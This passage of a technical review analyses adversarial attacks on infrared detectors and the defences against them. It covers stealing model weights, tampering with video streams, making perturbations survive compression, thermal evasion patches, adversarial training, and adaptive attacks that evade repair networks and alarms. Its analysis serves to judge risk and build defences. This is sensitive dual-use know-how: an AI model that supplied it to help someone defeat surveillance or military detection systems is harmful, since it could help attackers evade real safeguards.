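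Another explanation is that networks rely on texture while people rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two objects, they followed the shape in about 96 percent of cases, while ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, did so in 22 percent.

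Infrared detectors are not hard to fool, even though thermal images contain little texture, as the heavy losses of Zhao and colleagues' four detectors show. This suggests that reliance on natural texture is not the main weakness. In the TNO experiment, the pattern for daytime infrared did more damage than the one for visible light. Those detectors had different weights, so the comparison does not show that infrared is more vulnerable, but it also gives no sign that infrared offers protection.

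A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. A network may respond to fine detail whether or not the scene contains any, especially if it was first trained on colour photographs, as the detectors used by van Lier and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues were. The attacker can then add detail that a real thermal image would lack. This fits van Lier and colleagues' remark about high frequencies. It also implies a disadvantage for the attacker, because smooth sky or road has no natural texture to mask fine grain, so an observer may notice the grain more easily than in a photograph of a forest.

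People and networks also learn from different material. Osahor and Nasrabadi trained their classifier on thousands of cropped images from one collection. Boettcher and colleagues' observers needed less than an hour for each briefing and qualification test, and the test videos showed different people from the actor they had practised on. They could learn quickly because they already knew what a rifle, a shovel and a walking person look like. A network trained only on labelled crops can rely on any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not that pattern is the gun barrel.

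This explanation also applies less well to infrared images, because people have no lifetime of experience seeing heat. Untrained people find thermal images difficult, but nothing suggests that eight grey levels of grain would stop them from seeing a large vehicle. Their ability to see it more likely comes from general knowledge of shapes and the averaging described above than from training on thermal images. Comparing novices with trained operators on the same perturbed frames would test this.

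### An experiment for both claims

The ATR recordings would suit an observer study, because van Lier and colleagues have already attacked a detector on them. Researchers could take frames of the nine vehicles at several distances and prepare clean copies, copies with the trained pattern and copies with that pattern shuffled. Perturbation limits of 4, 8, 11 and 25 grey levels would cover the range from van Lier and colleagues' weakest pattern to Yu and Qi's limit. Trained operators and novices should take part, using the same screen and brightness that operators use at work.

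To test whether people notice the change, the researchers would first ask them to identify vehicles without saying that any images had been altered, then ask whether anything had looked unusual. Each person can answer this only once without forewarning, so the operators need to be divided among the versions. The researchers would then explain the attack, show pairs of clean and altered frames, and ask which is which. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With 15 observers judging 24 pairs each, the result would be accurate to about five percentage points if all 360 answers were independent, and somewhat less accurate in practice because answers from one person tend to agree. The test should include short video clips as well as still frames, since grain that stays in place while the camera moves may reveal the pattern.

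Researchers could test recognition with Boettcher and colleagues' procedure. Observers would have to score 95 percent in a qualification test and would then choose among nine vehicles for every image, with no time limit. To reduce learning, Boettcher and colleagues showed only half of their scenarios at each level of blur, and each observer here should likewise see a given frame in only one version. The researchers would also have to state beforehand how far accuracy could drop before they would no longer say that people recognise the target. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent, they would need about 1,100 answers per version, or 73 from each of 15 observers. With only a few dozen answers, they could miss a fall of that size and wrongly conclude that the perturbation had no effect.

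A separate search task would be closer to an operator's work. Observers would have a few seconds per frame to say whether it contains a vehicle, and some frames would be empty so that the researchers could count false alarms. Running the detector on the same frames, at a threshold fixed using clean images, would show how often people find the vehicles it misses.

If the trained pattern and its shuffled copy lower people's scores by the same amount, but only the trained one makes the detector miss vehicles, the perturbation affects people as ordinary noise. If the trained pattern hinders people more, they must rely on some of the same features that it exploits in the detector. Following Zhou and Firestone, the researchers could also show observers the two patterned versions of a frame side by side and ask which one made the detector miss the vehicle.

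## Can such an attack reach a working infrared system?

In the infrared studies of small perturbations, researchers used software to add the pattern to existing images. An attacker in the field has to insert it into a system that someone else owns and guards, after the sensor records the scene and before the network processes it, because the physics of heat and lenses prevents anyone from printing the pattern on a vehicle.

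### Access to the model and to the images

An attacker needs the detector's architecture and weights to compute the pattern, and control of the detector's input to apply it, for instance through the camera hardware or its video stream. Van Lier and colleagues give examples of how an attacker might get each. An insider at a partner organisation could leak the model, someone could steal it over a network, or an opponent could capture the equipment and reverse-engineer it. Someone could tamper with the input through the supply chain, a software update or maintenance work.

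The paper describes a successful attack as unlikely because military systems have several layers of protection, including encryption, access controls and physical security. It adds that these systems are still attractive targets because the consequences could be severe. It does not estimate the probability of success or the damage. The paper cites a public list of cyber incidents to show that intrusions happen, but intrusions in general are weak evidence of how often one attacker could obtain both a detector's weights and access to its images.

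An opponent who captures a vehicle may recover the detector from its computer, but that vehicle is then out of service. To use the adversarial pattern, the opponent still has to reach the image stream of another vehicle that runs the same weights. An update to the detector in the meantime could make the pattern much less effective.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that attackers would find it difficult to modify a model's input in the real world. This helps to justify their own approach, since they design physical attacks, but it agrees with TNO's judgement.

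The first step is easier with open models, since anyone can download their weights. Van Lier and colleagues note that many such models exist and that nobody knows how effective an attack computed on one of them would be. The owner of a working system will usually have retrained the model on infrared images, and perturbations often lose much of their effect on a network with different weights.

An intruder with this much access also has simpler options. Someone who controls the computer running the detector could delete the boxes from its output. Someone who controls only the video stream could replay old footage or paint the vehicle out of each frame, which would also deceive the operator. But painting out the vehicle requires finding it in every frame, and replayed footage looks wrong as soon as the camera turns. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the intruder adds the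 same numbers to every frame. It also leaves the detector's software unchanged, so a check of that software would find nothing. The attack therefore makes most sense for an intruder who can alter the stream but has little computing power there and cannot reach the detector.

### What happens to the pattern on its way to the network

A small pattern can lose much of its effect between the camera and the network. The table lists three places where the pattern could enter and the later steps that could change it.

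| Point of entry | Later steps that can change the pattern |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data inside the camera | Shutter correction, gain control, rounding, compression, resizing |
| Video stream between camera and computer | Compression, resizing |
| Network input in the computer's memory | None |

Most experiments correspond to the last row, the best case for the attacker. Van Lier and colleagues say access to the camera or its stream is enough, but their pattern has three channels and a thermal camera's stream has only one. Attacking there would require a single-channel version, which they did not test.

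Shutter correction could completely remove a fixed pattern. If the intruder adds the pattern to all raw data, it also appears in the image of the closed shutter, and the camera subtracts it along with its own fixed-pattern noise.

Automatic gain control changes the pattern's strength from frame to frame. If the intruder adds changes of up to 0.63 K to the raw data of a scene that spans 20 K, a linear mapping turns them into changes of up to eight grey levels. If a hot exhaust enters the frame and widens the span to 60 K, the same changes shrink to 2.7 levels. In the TNO experiment, even a pattern trained at four levels barely changed the share of vehicles found. If the camera turns to an even field that spans only 5 K, the changes grow to 32 levels and would be easy to see.

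Rounding to whole grey levels shifts each value by at most half a level. This erases the weakest published perturbations but hardly affects a perturbation of eight levels.

Lossy compression does more damage because it discards fine detail first. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. In the JPEG standard's example table, the steps are between 10 and 16 for the coarsest waves and 99 for the finest. Random grain of eight grey levels gives every wave a typical strength of 8. In a smooth patch of sky, some of the coarse waves survive the rounding, but JPEG sets the finest wave to zero because it would need a strength of about 50 to survive. At a high quality setting, with steps a fifth as large, about one in five of the finest waves would survive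 too.

Lossless compression preserves the pattern, but the size of the compressed file can reveal it. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the added fine detail makes files larger. If each pixel randomly goes up or down by eight levels, the pattern can add as much as one bit per pixel, or about 41 kilobytes for a smooth frame of 640 by 512 pixels.

Then the software resizes the frame to fit the network. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, scaled their images to 416 by 416 pixels because their version of YOLOv3 required it. When a 640 by 512 frame is scaled to that size, each new pixel replaces about 1.9 original ones. If the software averages them, random grain of eight levels falls to about 5.8, and grain that alternates from one pixel to the next weakens more. Software that picks the nearest original pixel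 would keep the grain at eight levels but drop almost half of the pattern's values.

The attacker can prepare for these steps by minimising the average loss over many simulated versions of the image with different contrast, compression and scale. Researchers who build physical attacks do something similar to allow for noise and changes in viewpoint. But a pattern made to work under many conditions within the same limit will usually work less well under each of them. Van Lier and colleagues varied the frames during training, but they report no test in which compression or resizing altered the finished pattern.

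### Why nobody can print the pattern on a vehicle

An attacker who cannot reach the image stream might try to put the pattern on the target. For ordinary cameras, researchers print adversarial patterns on paper or cloth. Zhu and colleagues (2021) note that infrared images cannot be printed this way. Ink changes the colour of a surface, but a thermal camera records its temperature and emissivity.

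A pattern made of warm and cool spots blurs because heat flows sideways through the material. In a thin sheet, a temperature difference spreads over a distance of roughly

s = √(k × d / h)

where k is the thermal conductivity of the material, d its thickness and h the rate at which the surface loses heat. For a steel car panel 0.8 millimetres thick, with k = 50 and h = 10 in standard units, s is about 6 centimetres. With a Tau 2 camera, one pixel covers 13 centimetres of a car at 100 metres. If adjacent pixels alternate between warm and cool, about 30 percent of the intended contrast remains. At 25 metres a pixel covers only 3 centimetres, and about 3 percent remains. Cloth conducts heat far less well, so spots on clothing stay sharper, but clothing folds and moves.

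Differences in emissivity do not spread, but they produce an unstable pattern. A surface that emits less radiation reflects more from its surroundings, so the apparent temperature difference between two neighbouring spots is approximately

difference in emissivity × (surface temperature − temperature of the surroundings)

If a panel is 20 K warmer than the sky and ground it reflects, an emissivity difference of 0.03 looks like a temperature difference of 0.6 K, which is close to the TNO pattern's strength in a scene that spans 20 K. If the panel is only 5 K warmer, the apparent difference shrinks to 0.15 K. If the panel becomes colder than its surroundings, the pattern's warm and cool spots swap, and it pushes the detector's score in the wrong direction.

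The lens blurs fine detail further. Teledyne FLIR recorded its road scenes through a 13-millimetre f/1.0 lens, onto a sensor with pixels about 17 micrometres wide. Even a perfect f/1.0 lens would spread long-wave infrared from a single point over a spot about 24 micrometres across, compared with 1.3 micrometres for green light, because infrared has a longer wavelength.

Even without blur, distance and viewing angle are a problem. A digital perturbation has one value for each pixel of the image, wherever the target is, but a pattern attached to a car appears twice as large at 50 metres as at 100, and different panels are visible from the front than from the side. The TNO pattern also covers the ground and sky around the vehicle, which an attacker cannot paint.

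*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* concludes that attacks which change pixel values, including Osahor and Nasrabadi's, do not apply in the physical world. In two experiments, attacks weakened when the pattern had to be physically possible. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues first let an algorithm choose every pixel of a simulated patch on a person's upper body. The patch lowered the detector's score by 74.57 percent, but it looked like noise, so they abandoned it. When they restricted the patch to 22 smooth spots, each with the measured heat profile of a small bulb, the drop shrank to 64.12 percent. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, the success rate in simulation fell from 100 to 93.6 percent once the algorithm had to gather scattered dots into a compact shape.

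Unlike thermal cameras, near-infrared cameras record reflected light, so an attacker can change the image with a lamp or projector without altering the target's temperature. Zhu and colleagues mention a 2018 attack that fooled a face recognition system with infrared diodes under a hat. Such results provide little evidence about attacks on thermal cameras.

### Large shapes made of heat and cold

Physical attacks on thermal detectors use large, simple shapes. The 2021 attack used bulbs to add warm spots, but most later designs make part of the target look cold. The 2023 patches, Yong and colleagues' Fourier shapes and the clothing in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study cover part of a person with material that blocks heat, while Hu and colleagues use cold patches. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* uses a metal film with an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the car's surface, so the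 film looks dark even when it is as warm as the car. According to the 2026 clothing study, other researchers have made boards and clothes from materials with different emissivities.

The table compares their tests that used real objects. Percentages are attack success rates, except for the bulbs, where they are drops in average precision (AP).

| Attack | Detector | Test conditions | Result | Control |
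|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bulbs, 2021 | YOLOv3 | People 3–15 m away, 20 videos | AP down 34.48% | Blank board: AP down 14.91% |
| Insulating patch, 2023 | YOLOv3 | Person 4 m away, indoors, from the front | 94.67% | None with real patches |
| Car stickers, 2024 | Faster R-CNN | Two cars, engines running, two kinds of car park | 91.49% | Random shapes: 6.21%; no stickers: 0.66% |
| Fourier shape, 2026 | YOLOv3 | Person walking from 45 to 15 m | 100% beyond 35 m, 31% within 25 m | Person without a patch |
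| Universal cold patches, 2026 | YOLOv3 | People 4.8–8.4 m away | 92.59% | None reported |
| Clothing from 3D models, 2026 | YOLOv9 | Indoors and outdoors | 80.11% and 76.85% | Random patches: 26.53% and 23.03% |

The controls matter because covering part of a warm body disturbs a detector whatever the shape of the covering. In the bulb test, a blank board of the same size caused over two fifths of the fall in AP. Randomly placed patches on clothing hid the wearer about a quarter of the time. Assuming the designed clothing succeeds in every case where random patches do, it succeeds in 73 percent of the remaining cases indoors and 70 percent outdoors.

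The car sticker test has the best controls of the six. Stickers cut to random shapes hid the cars only 6 percent of the time, so the metal film alone explains little of the result. When the engines had been off for an hour, the success rate fell only to 88.42 percent, although the pattern was less distinct. But the test counted a car as hidden when the detector's confidence was below 0.6, which is a lenient threshold. It also used only one model of car, the same one the researchers had used to build their simulation.

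For the insulating patch of 2023, the researchers varied shape and position only in simulation. The learned shape in the learned position succeeded 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.68 percent for the learned shape in random positions and 54.16 percent for other shapes in the learned position. The 94.67 percent success rate with a real patch comes from about 200 frames of a person who moved slightly in front of the camera for 20 seconds, so the effective sample is much smaller than 200. Success fell to 76.70 percent when the person sat down. In a separate test on a vehicle seen from above, the attack succeeded against the detector Rotated Cascade R-CNN in 696 of 750 frames, all from one video.

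Hu and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. Their arrangement of cold patches hid 62 percent of people from YOLOv3 in simulation but 93 percent in the physical test. Real conditions usually weaken an attack, so the physical test was probably easier, perhaps because it used fewer people and scenes. The paper shows the wearer carrying the patches in a transparent raincoat. Plastic that lets visible light through can still block thermal radiation, so the raincoat may have helped to hide the wearer. A test with the raincoat but no patches would have shown whether it did.

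### Distance and confidence threshold

Two of the attacks weaken as the target moves away, and one becomes stronger. The insulating patch succeeded 94.67 percent of the time at 4 metres and 77.25 percent at 6 metres. Hu and colleagues report 100 percent success up to 6 metres and 85 percent at 8.4 metres, a decline they attribute to the image losing fine thermal contrast as the person gets smaller in it. Yong and colleagues' shape hid a person 31 percent of the time between 15 and 25 metres, 88 percent between 25 and 35, and always between 35 and 45. They explain that the detector picks up more detail of the body at close range.

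Both explanations can be true. A patch works best when its shape is still sharp in the image but the rest of the body gives the detector little information. The tests used different cameras, patches and people, so they do not establish a single best distance. They do show that a success rate means little unless the distance is reported, since a shape that hides someone at 40 metres may stop working as that person approaches.

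Success rates also vary with conditions at the same distance. With the threshold at 0.5 and the person 20 metres away, Yong and colleagues measured success rates of 44 percent with a moving camera, 74 percent with a moving person, and 96 percent with a person standing still at night. The walking test's rate of 31 percent was lower, even though its range of 15 to 25 metres included 20. Because results for one patch vary this much between tests, a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

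The threshold makes an even larger difference. In the walking test, the attack's success rate beyond 35 metres was 100 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 percent at 0.1. Between 15 and 25 metres, it fell from 31 to 4 percent. In most frames the detector still produced a low-confidence box around the person, so an operator who lowered the threshold could see many of these people again.

Only one physical test measured transfer to other detectors, and the effect was modest. For the bulb study, the researchers designed a second board against three detectors at once and tested it on two others. AP fell by 21.67 percent for Cascade R-CNN and 25.17 percent for RetinaNet. The researchers give no figures for a blank board on these two detectors, but a blank board alone lowered YOLOv3's AP by 14.91 percent. The car stickers transferred far better, with success rates of 73 to 96 percent on six other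 detectors, but this was tested only in simulation.

### Large shapes and small perturbations

The physical attacks change the image far more than a small perturbation does. If a person appears at grey level 200, a black patch changes the pixels it covers by 200 levels, or 25 times the TNO limit. The heat spot from one bulb was measured at about 10.6 degrees above its surroundings at its peak, while the TNO limit corresponds to 0.63 K in a scene that spans 20 K. Such large, strong shapes also survive image processing. In simulation, the car stickers succeeded 96 percent of the time with no defence and at least 89 percent of the time after JPEG compression or any of four other defences.

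Patches probably also fool the detector in a different way from small perturbations. Hu and colleagues varied the brightness of their simulated patches. Black patches hid 62 percent of people, white ones hid 52 percent, and all the greys they tried scored between the two. If the attack depended on precise pixel values, changing black to white should have ruined it. It seems to work mainly by breaking up the body's outline and even warmth, which a small perturbation leaves intact.

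Success with physical patches therefore does not show that a pattern of eight grey levels could reach a working detector, or that it would still work after compression and resizing. Nor is a detector safe from an intruder in the image stream because printed patterns fail. The digital attack requires a stolen model and access to guarded electronics, while the physical attack requires some material and a chance to wear it or stick it on.

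Physical and digital attacks also differ in what the operator can see. When researchers call a physical attack stealthy, they usually mean that a passer-by without a thermal camera would notice nothing unusual. The clothing of 2026 has its patches on the inside and looks ordinary to the eye, but in a thermal image the patches are dark squares on a warm body. Hu and colleagues asked twenty volunteers to rate how inconspicuous their patches were in sample images, but did not ask them to find anyone. The average rating was 3.6 out of 5. At 40 metres a person is still many pixels tall, and an operator who looks at the right part of the frame would probably see someone with odd dark shapes on the chest. With a small digital perturbation, the operator would see the person but might find nothing odd in the image to explain why the detector missed them.

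## What makes an infrared detector harder to fool?

Adversarial training is the most tested defence for infrared detectors. The defender perturbs the training images with the same kind of attack that the detector may later face. Other defences repair each image before detection or look for signs of tampering.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights W that keep the loss small even when an attacker perturbs every training image as harmfully as the limit allows:

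minimise over W the mean of [maximum over η of L(x + η, y, W)], with no entry of η larger than ε

Here x is a training image and y is its correct boxes and labels. Finding the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD. It holds the weights fixed while it perturbs a batch of images, then holds those images fixed while it adjusts the weights. Because the perturbations depend on the weights, the program has to compute new ones for the next batch.

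Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as long. Zhao and colleagues compare several adversarial training methods, which take between 8.5 and 10 hours to train YOLO-v8 for 100 passes through the M³FD images, but they don't report how long ordinary training takes.

The linear scorer from earlier suggests why adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. With 2,960 weights of size 0.05, changes of 0.01 per pixel can lower its score by 1.48. Suppose adversarial training concentrates the weights on the 500 most informative pixels, at 0.1 each, and sets the rest to zero. The same attack can then lower the score by 500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.5, so an 80 percent probability of "target" drops to 71 percent instead of 48. But the scorer can no longer use the small amount of information in the other 2,460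 pixels, which helped it on clean images.

Training a real detector to resist attacks can greatly reduce its accuracy on clean images. One of the methods in the comparison, multi-task domain training (MTD), computes one perturbation that raises the class loss and another that raises the position loss, then trains the detector on whichever does more harm. On the FLIR road scenes, MTD raised YOLO-v8's mAP under PGD attack from 9.3 to 39.8 but lowered its clean mAP from 68.7 to 45.1. At those scores, the MTD detector would do better on average only if an attacker perturbed more than 44 percent of the frames. The average is a poor guide when an attacker can choose the most critical moment, but few owners would accept such a drop in accuracy in everyday use.

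### Knowledge-guided adversarial training

In March 2026 Zhao and colleagues built the usual order of brightness between classes into adversarial training and called the result knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT). Before training, a program averages the grey levels inside the labelled boxes of each class, does the same for the background, and ranks the averages. During training it repeats the calculation with the boxes that the detector predicts on the perturbed image. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient then compares the two rankings:

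ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [K × (K² − 1)]

K is the number of ranked classes, including the background, and d is the difference between a class's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The coefficient changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and the program cannot optimise it directly. Instead, the program multiplies each image's detection loss by a weight:

w₁ = 1 − ln(1 + 0.5ρ)

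This weight is 0.59 when the rankings agree and 1.69 when they are reversed, so images with a wrong order count for more.

Another weight depends on how stable the order is. For each pair of classes, the program counts the training images in which the first class is brighter, subtracts those in which it is darker, and divides the absolute difference by the number of images that contain both. A result of 1 means that the order never changes, and 0 means that either order is equally common. The average over all pairs in an image is its stability S, which gives

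w₂ = (0.95 + 0.1S)^1.1

In an invented image with three classes, the average grey level is 90 for road (the background), 140 for a car and 170 for a person. An attack makes the detector shift the person's box sideways until half of it covers road. The average inside the box falls to 130, below the car's.

| Class | True average | True rank | Average in predicted boxes | Predicted rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
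| Road | 90 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 140 | 2 | 140 | 3 | 1 |
| Person | 170 | 3 | 130 | 2 | 1 |

The coefficient is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5, which gives w₁ = 0.78. Suppose people are brighter than cars in 90 percent of the training images, people brighter than road in 95 percent, and cars brighter than road in 70 percent. The three stabilities are then 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, so S is 0.7 and w₂ is 1.02. The program multiplies the image's loss by 0.79. With the correct order it would have used 0.61, so the shifted box makes this image count about 30 percent more.

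KGAT's ranking gives an image more weight when a box moves, but it handles a vanished target less sensibly. When a class is missing from the predictions, the program leaves it out of both rankings. If the detector loses the person, only road and car remain, and because their order is correct, the image gets the lowest weight. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by including candidate boxes with confidences as low as 0.05, and the ordinary detection loss still penalises the miss.

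### Results on six detectors

The next table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5. SALC (selective adversarial learning with constraints) combines adversarial training with changes to the network and was usually the best of the earlier methods. The attack is PGD on the position loss, again with a limit of 8/255. EFLNet and InfMAE are networks designed for infrared images, and KAIST is a set of street scenes where nearly all the labelled objects are pedestrians.

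| Detector | Images | Clean: ordinary | Clean: SALC | Clean: SALC + KGAT | PGD: ordinary | PGD: SALC | PGD: SALC + KGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | M³FD | 71.3 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 9.2 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| YOLO-v8 | M³FD | 81.6 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 12.7 | 60.7 | 67.1 |
| EFLNet | M³FD | 88.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 7.3 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| InfMAE | M³FD | 84.7 | 76.3 | 80.4 | 11.0 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| YOLO-v8 | FLIR | 68.7 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 9.3 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
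| DINO | FLIR | 76.7 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 14.1 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | KAIST | 66.2 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 54.7 | 60.6 |
| YOLO-v8 | KAIST | 74.9 | 62.0 | 67.2 | 8.7 | 51.1 | 58.2 |

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training itself. Adding KGAT to SALC brings another 3 to 7 points under attack and recovers 2 to 5 points on clean images. With both methods, the defended YOLO-v8 does better on average than the undefended one on the FLIR images once about 10 percent of frames are attacked. SSD remains the weakest detector, still losing over 40 percent of its clean score.

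The paper highlights an average improvement of 9.0 percent over the second-best method for DINO on the FLIR images. The only matching figure in the results is the gain from adding KGAT to MTD, which raised the average score by 9.0 percentage points, from 52.8 to 61.8. But MTD was not the second-best method. SALC scored 60.0, and adding KGAT raised that to 64.8, a gain of 4.8 points. These averages combine the clean score with scores under five attacks and three ordinary disturbances, so they do not measure resistance to attack alone.

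Zhao and colleagues don't report recall or the number of missed targets for these digital attacks, and none of the attacks is designed specifically to make detectors miss targets. Part of the gain comes from better-fitting boxes. For YOLO-v8 on M³FD, under an attack that alternates between the class and position losses, KGAT added 8.6 points to SALC's mAP at an overlap of 0.5 and 11.1 at 0.75.

The protection carries over only weakly to patches. The researchers selected FLIR images in which YOLO-v8 found the pedestrians with high confidence, then attacked them with the infrared patches from 2023. The patches hid 71 percent of the pedestrians from the detector trained with SALC, and 66 percent when KGAT was added. They probably still work because a patch changes its pixels by far more than the eight grey levels used in training.

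### Can a ranking of averages stop a perturbation?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the ranking is a reliable guide because a moderate attack cannot reverse it. This is true of the image, where a limit of eight grey levels lets two class averages move towards each other by at most 16 levels, too few to swap the car and the person in the example.

The detector can still miss the person. Suppose the linear scorer has equal numbers of positive and negative weights, both on the target and around it. The most harmful perturbation then brightens as many pixels as it darkens in each area, so neither area's average brightness changes. A small perturbation relies on the arrangement of individual pixels, which an average discards. With a limit of 8/255, the score falls by 4.6, which lowers a probability of 80 percent to 4 percent.

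KGAT uses the ranking only to decide how much each training image counts, and does not check it when the finished detector is running. Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that this reweighting reduces the expected ranking error, but the proof assumes that a reweighted update improves detection most for the classes that stand out most from the background. That assumption is close to the conclusion the proof should establish, so the case for KGAT depends on the experiments.

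Those experiments do show a benefit from reweighting. For YOLO-v8 on M³FD, MTD alone scored 56.3 under a PGD attack on the position. Adding the ranking weight raised the score to 63.8, and adding the stability weight as well raised it to 67.7. The last gain of 3.9 points is surprisingly large, since the stability weight can only vary between 0.95 and 1.06. Chance may account for some of it, because the tables give one result per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs.

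It is less certain whether the physics matters. An older method that weights classes without using information about heat reached 61.2 in the same test, so other forms of reweighting can produce part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with the number of class relations, and point out that KGAT added more to DINO's average on M³FD (7.5 points) than on KAIST (6.1). But it added only 4.8 on FLIR, which has fifteen classes. With MTD as the starting point, the gains on FLIR and KAIST were nearly equal, at 9.0 and 8.9 points. A control with randomly shuffled rankings, like the shuffled pattern in the TNO experiment, would show how much the true order contributes.

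KGAT also needs reasonably accurate labels, because a loose box mixes the target with its surroundings. When the researchers shifted and resized the training boxes by up to 30 percent, YOLO-v8's score under the alternating attack fell from 69.9 to 59.3 with KGAT. With SALC alone, it fell from 61.3 to 49.3, so KGAT kept its advantage.

### Noise and blur are different problems

A detector that copes with noise, blur or poor contrast may still fail under attack, because attackers look for the pixel changes that lower its scores most. Training a detector to resist attacks can also make it worse at handling ordinary disturbances. After a blur with a radius of four pixels, YOLO-v8 with ordinary training scored 57.3 on M³FD, while the version trained with SALC scored 43.9. KGAT raised that only to 52.4.

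Not all methods described as "adversarial" address adversarial perturbations. In *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) also train a detector against a worst case, but they choose it from ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. One network learns which corruption harms the detector most, and the detector learns from both clean and corrupted images.

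Liu and colleagues' detectors mark the pixels that belong to a target, and the score is the overlap (IoU) between the marked and the true pixels, from 0 to 100. Gaussian noise reduced the score of DNANet, a network for small targets, from 76.6 to 2.8. After the new training, it scored 17.4 under the same noise, and its average over nine corruptions rose from 33.3 to 41.5. Liu and colleagues did not test perturbations computed from the detector's gradients, so their results are useful for judging performance in bad conditions but are not evidence of resistance to an attack.

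### Repairing the image before detection

A defender can also leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the image. *Adversarial Defense Technology for Small Infrared Targets* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does this with a generative adversarial network, two networks that train against each other. The first, the generator, estimates the perturbation in an image, and the software then removes it. During training, the researchers also add the estimate to a clean image, and the second network, the discriminator, checks pixel by pixel whether the result looks like a genuine adversarial image. The loss also measures how well an existing detector finds the targets in the repaired image.

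Training on only one attack would teach the generator little, so Yu and colleagues created training perturbations that distort the internal feature maps of ResNet18, a common image classifier, at several depths. They then tested the generator against these perturbations and six standard attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They report that every detector they tried kept more than 75 percent of its original accuracy under attack, and that the repair step reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 7 percent.

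Keeping 75 percent can still mean losing many faint targets, and the dataset is small, with 1,367 images, about 270 of them used for testing. The two black-box attacks ran for only 60 iterations, which is a short search for an attacker who sees only the network's outputs.

The generator also contains a module that extracts high frequencies, because Yu and colleagues expect most of the noise there. Removing the module lowered recall more than precision, so the module apparently helps prevent missed targets. This design may work better against grainy perturbations than smooth ones, such as those from a low-pass version of Yu and Qi's frequency-filtered attack, but nobody has tested it against that attack.

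Two other defences are designed for patches. According to Zhao and colleagues, Strack and colleagues (2024) add random patches to the training images of a person detector, and DIFFender (2024) uses a diffusion model to locate and restore the attacked region. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into plausible images step by step, so it can fill in an area that a patch has covered. Neither defence transfers easily to small perturbations. Training with random patches helps a detector cope with hidden body parts, but a perturbation of eight grey levels hides nothing. DIFFender has no separate region to locate when the perturbation covers the whole frame. A diffusion model could redraw the entire frame, but that might also remove a target that covers only a few pixels. Zhao and colleagues include neither defence in their comparison.

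### Looking for signs of an attack

A system could raise an alarm when it finds a perturbation, instead of trying to resist it. Van Lier and colleagues suggest looking for unusual high frequencies with a Fourier transform, or for compressed files that are larger than normal. They did not test either method.

In a scene that spans 20 K, an uncooled camera's noise is about 0.6 grey levels, so adversarial grain of eight grey levels should be easy to find in a smooth area. It should be harder to find in a scene that spans 3 K, where the noise reaches about four levels. The alarm threshold would therefore have to change with the camera's gain. The check would also need a very low false-alarm rate, because a camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Wrongly flagging one clean frame in a thousand would raise 108 false alarms an hour.

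A low-pass perturbation could pass both checks. It adds little fine detail, so it hardly changes the size of a compressed file. Its broad light and dark areas also resemble clouds or unevenly heated ground. Smoothing usually weakens an attack, so the attacker might need a larger perturbation, which people could see more easily.

A universal pattern is easier to expose over time, whatever its frequencies. If the camera pans, each pixel records many parts of the scene while the pattern stays in place. If a pixel's brightness varies by 40 grey levels from frame to frame, averaging 900 independent frames would reduce that variation to 40/√900, or 1.3 levels, but a pattern of eight levels would remain. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the average would need more than 900 frames, which is 30 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The software would also have to separate the pattern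 from the sensor's own fixed-pattern noise.

The closest test of an attack alarm on real recordings used near-infrared light. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns of squares onto traffic signs with an infrared torch. In digital tests, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only from 95 to 63 percent. They then built an alarm that counts the separate shapes in a picture of the sign, since the projected squares add many. The alarm missed 2 percent of attacks filmed with a still camera and 25 percent of those filmed from a moving car.

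From the car, the check also misjudged about 3.4 percent of clean pictures, or about one every second at 30 frames per second. Zimmer and colleagues set the alarm threshold using pictures from the same experiments, so the check may do worse on new roads. Counting shapes would not work on a thermal frame with fine grain, but the check did worse on moving pictures than on still ones, and any alarm tested only under steady conditions could have the same problem.

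### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its calculation. Suppose a repair network G cleans each image before detection. The attacker then computes the perturbation through both networks:

minimise L(G(x + η); ∅, W), with no entry of η larger than ε

The gradient passes through G as it does through any other layers. To get past an alarm, the attacker adds a penalty:

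minimise L(x + η; ∅, W) + λ × T(x + η)

T measures the property the alarm checks, such as the strength of high frequencies, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. A defence that stops every standard attack may still fail against this one, because the standard attacks were not designed to evade the defence.

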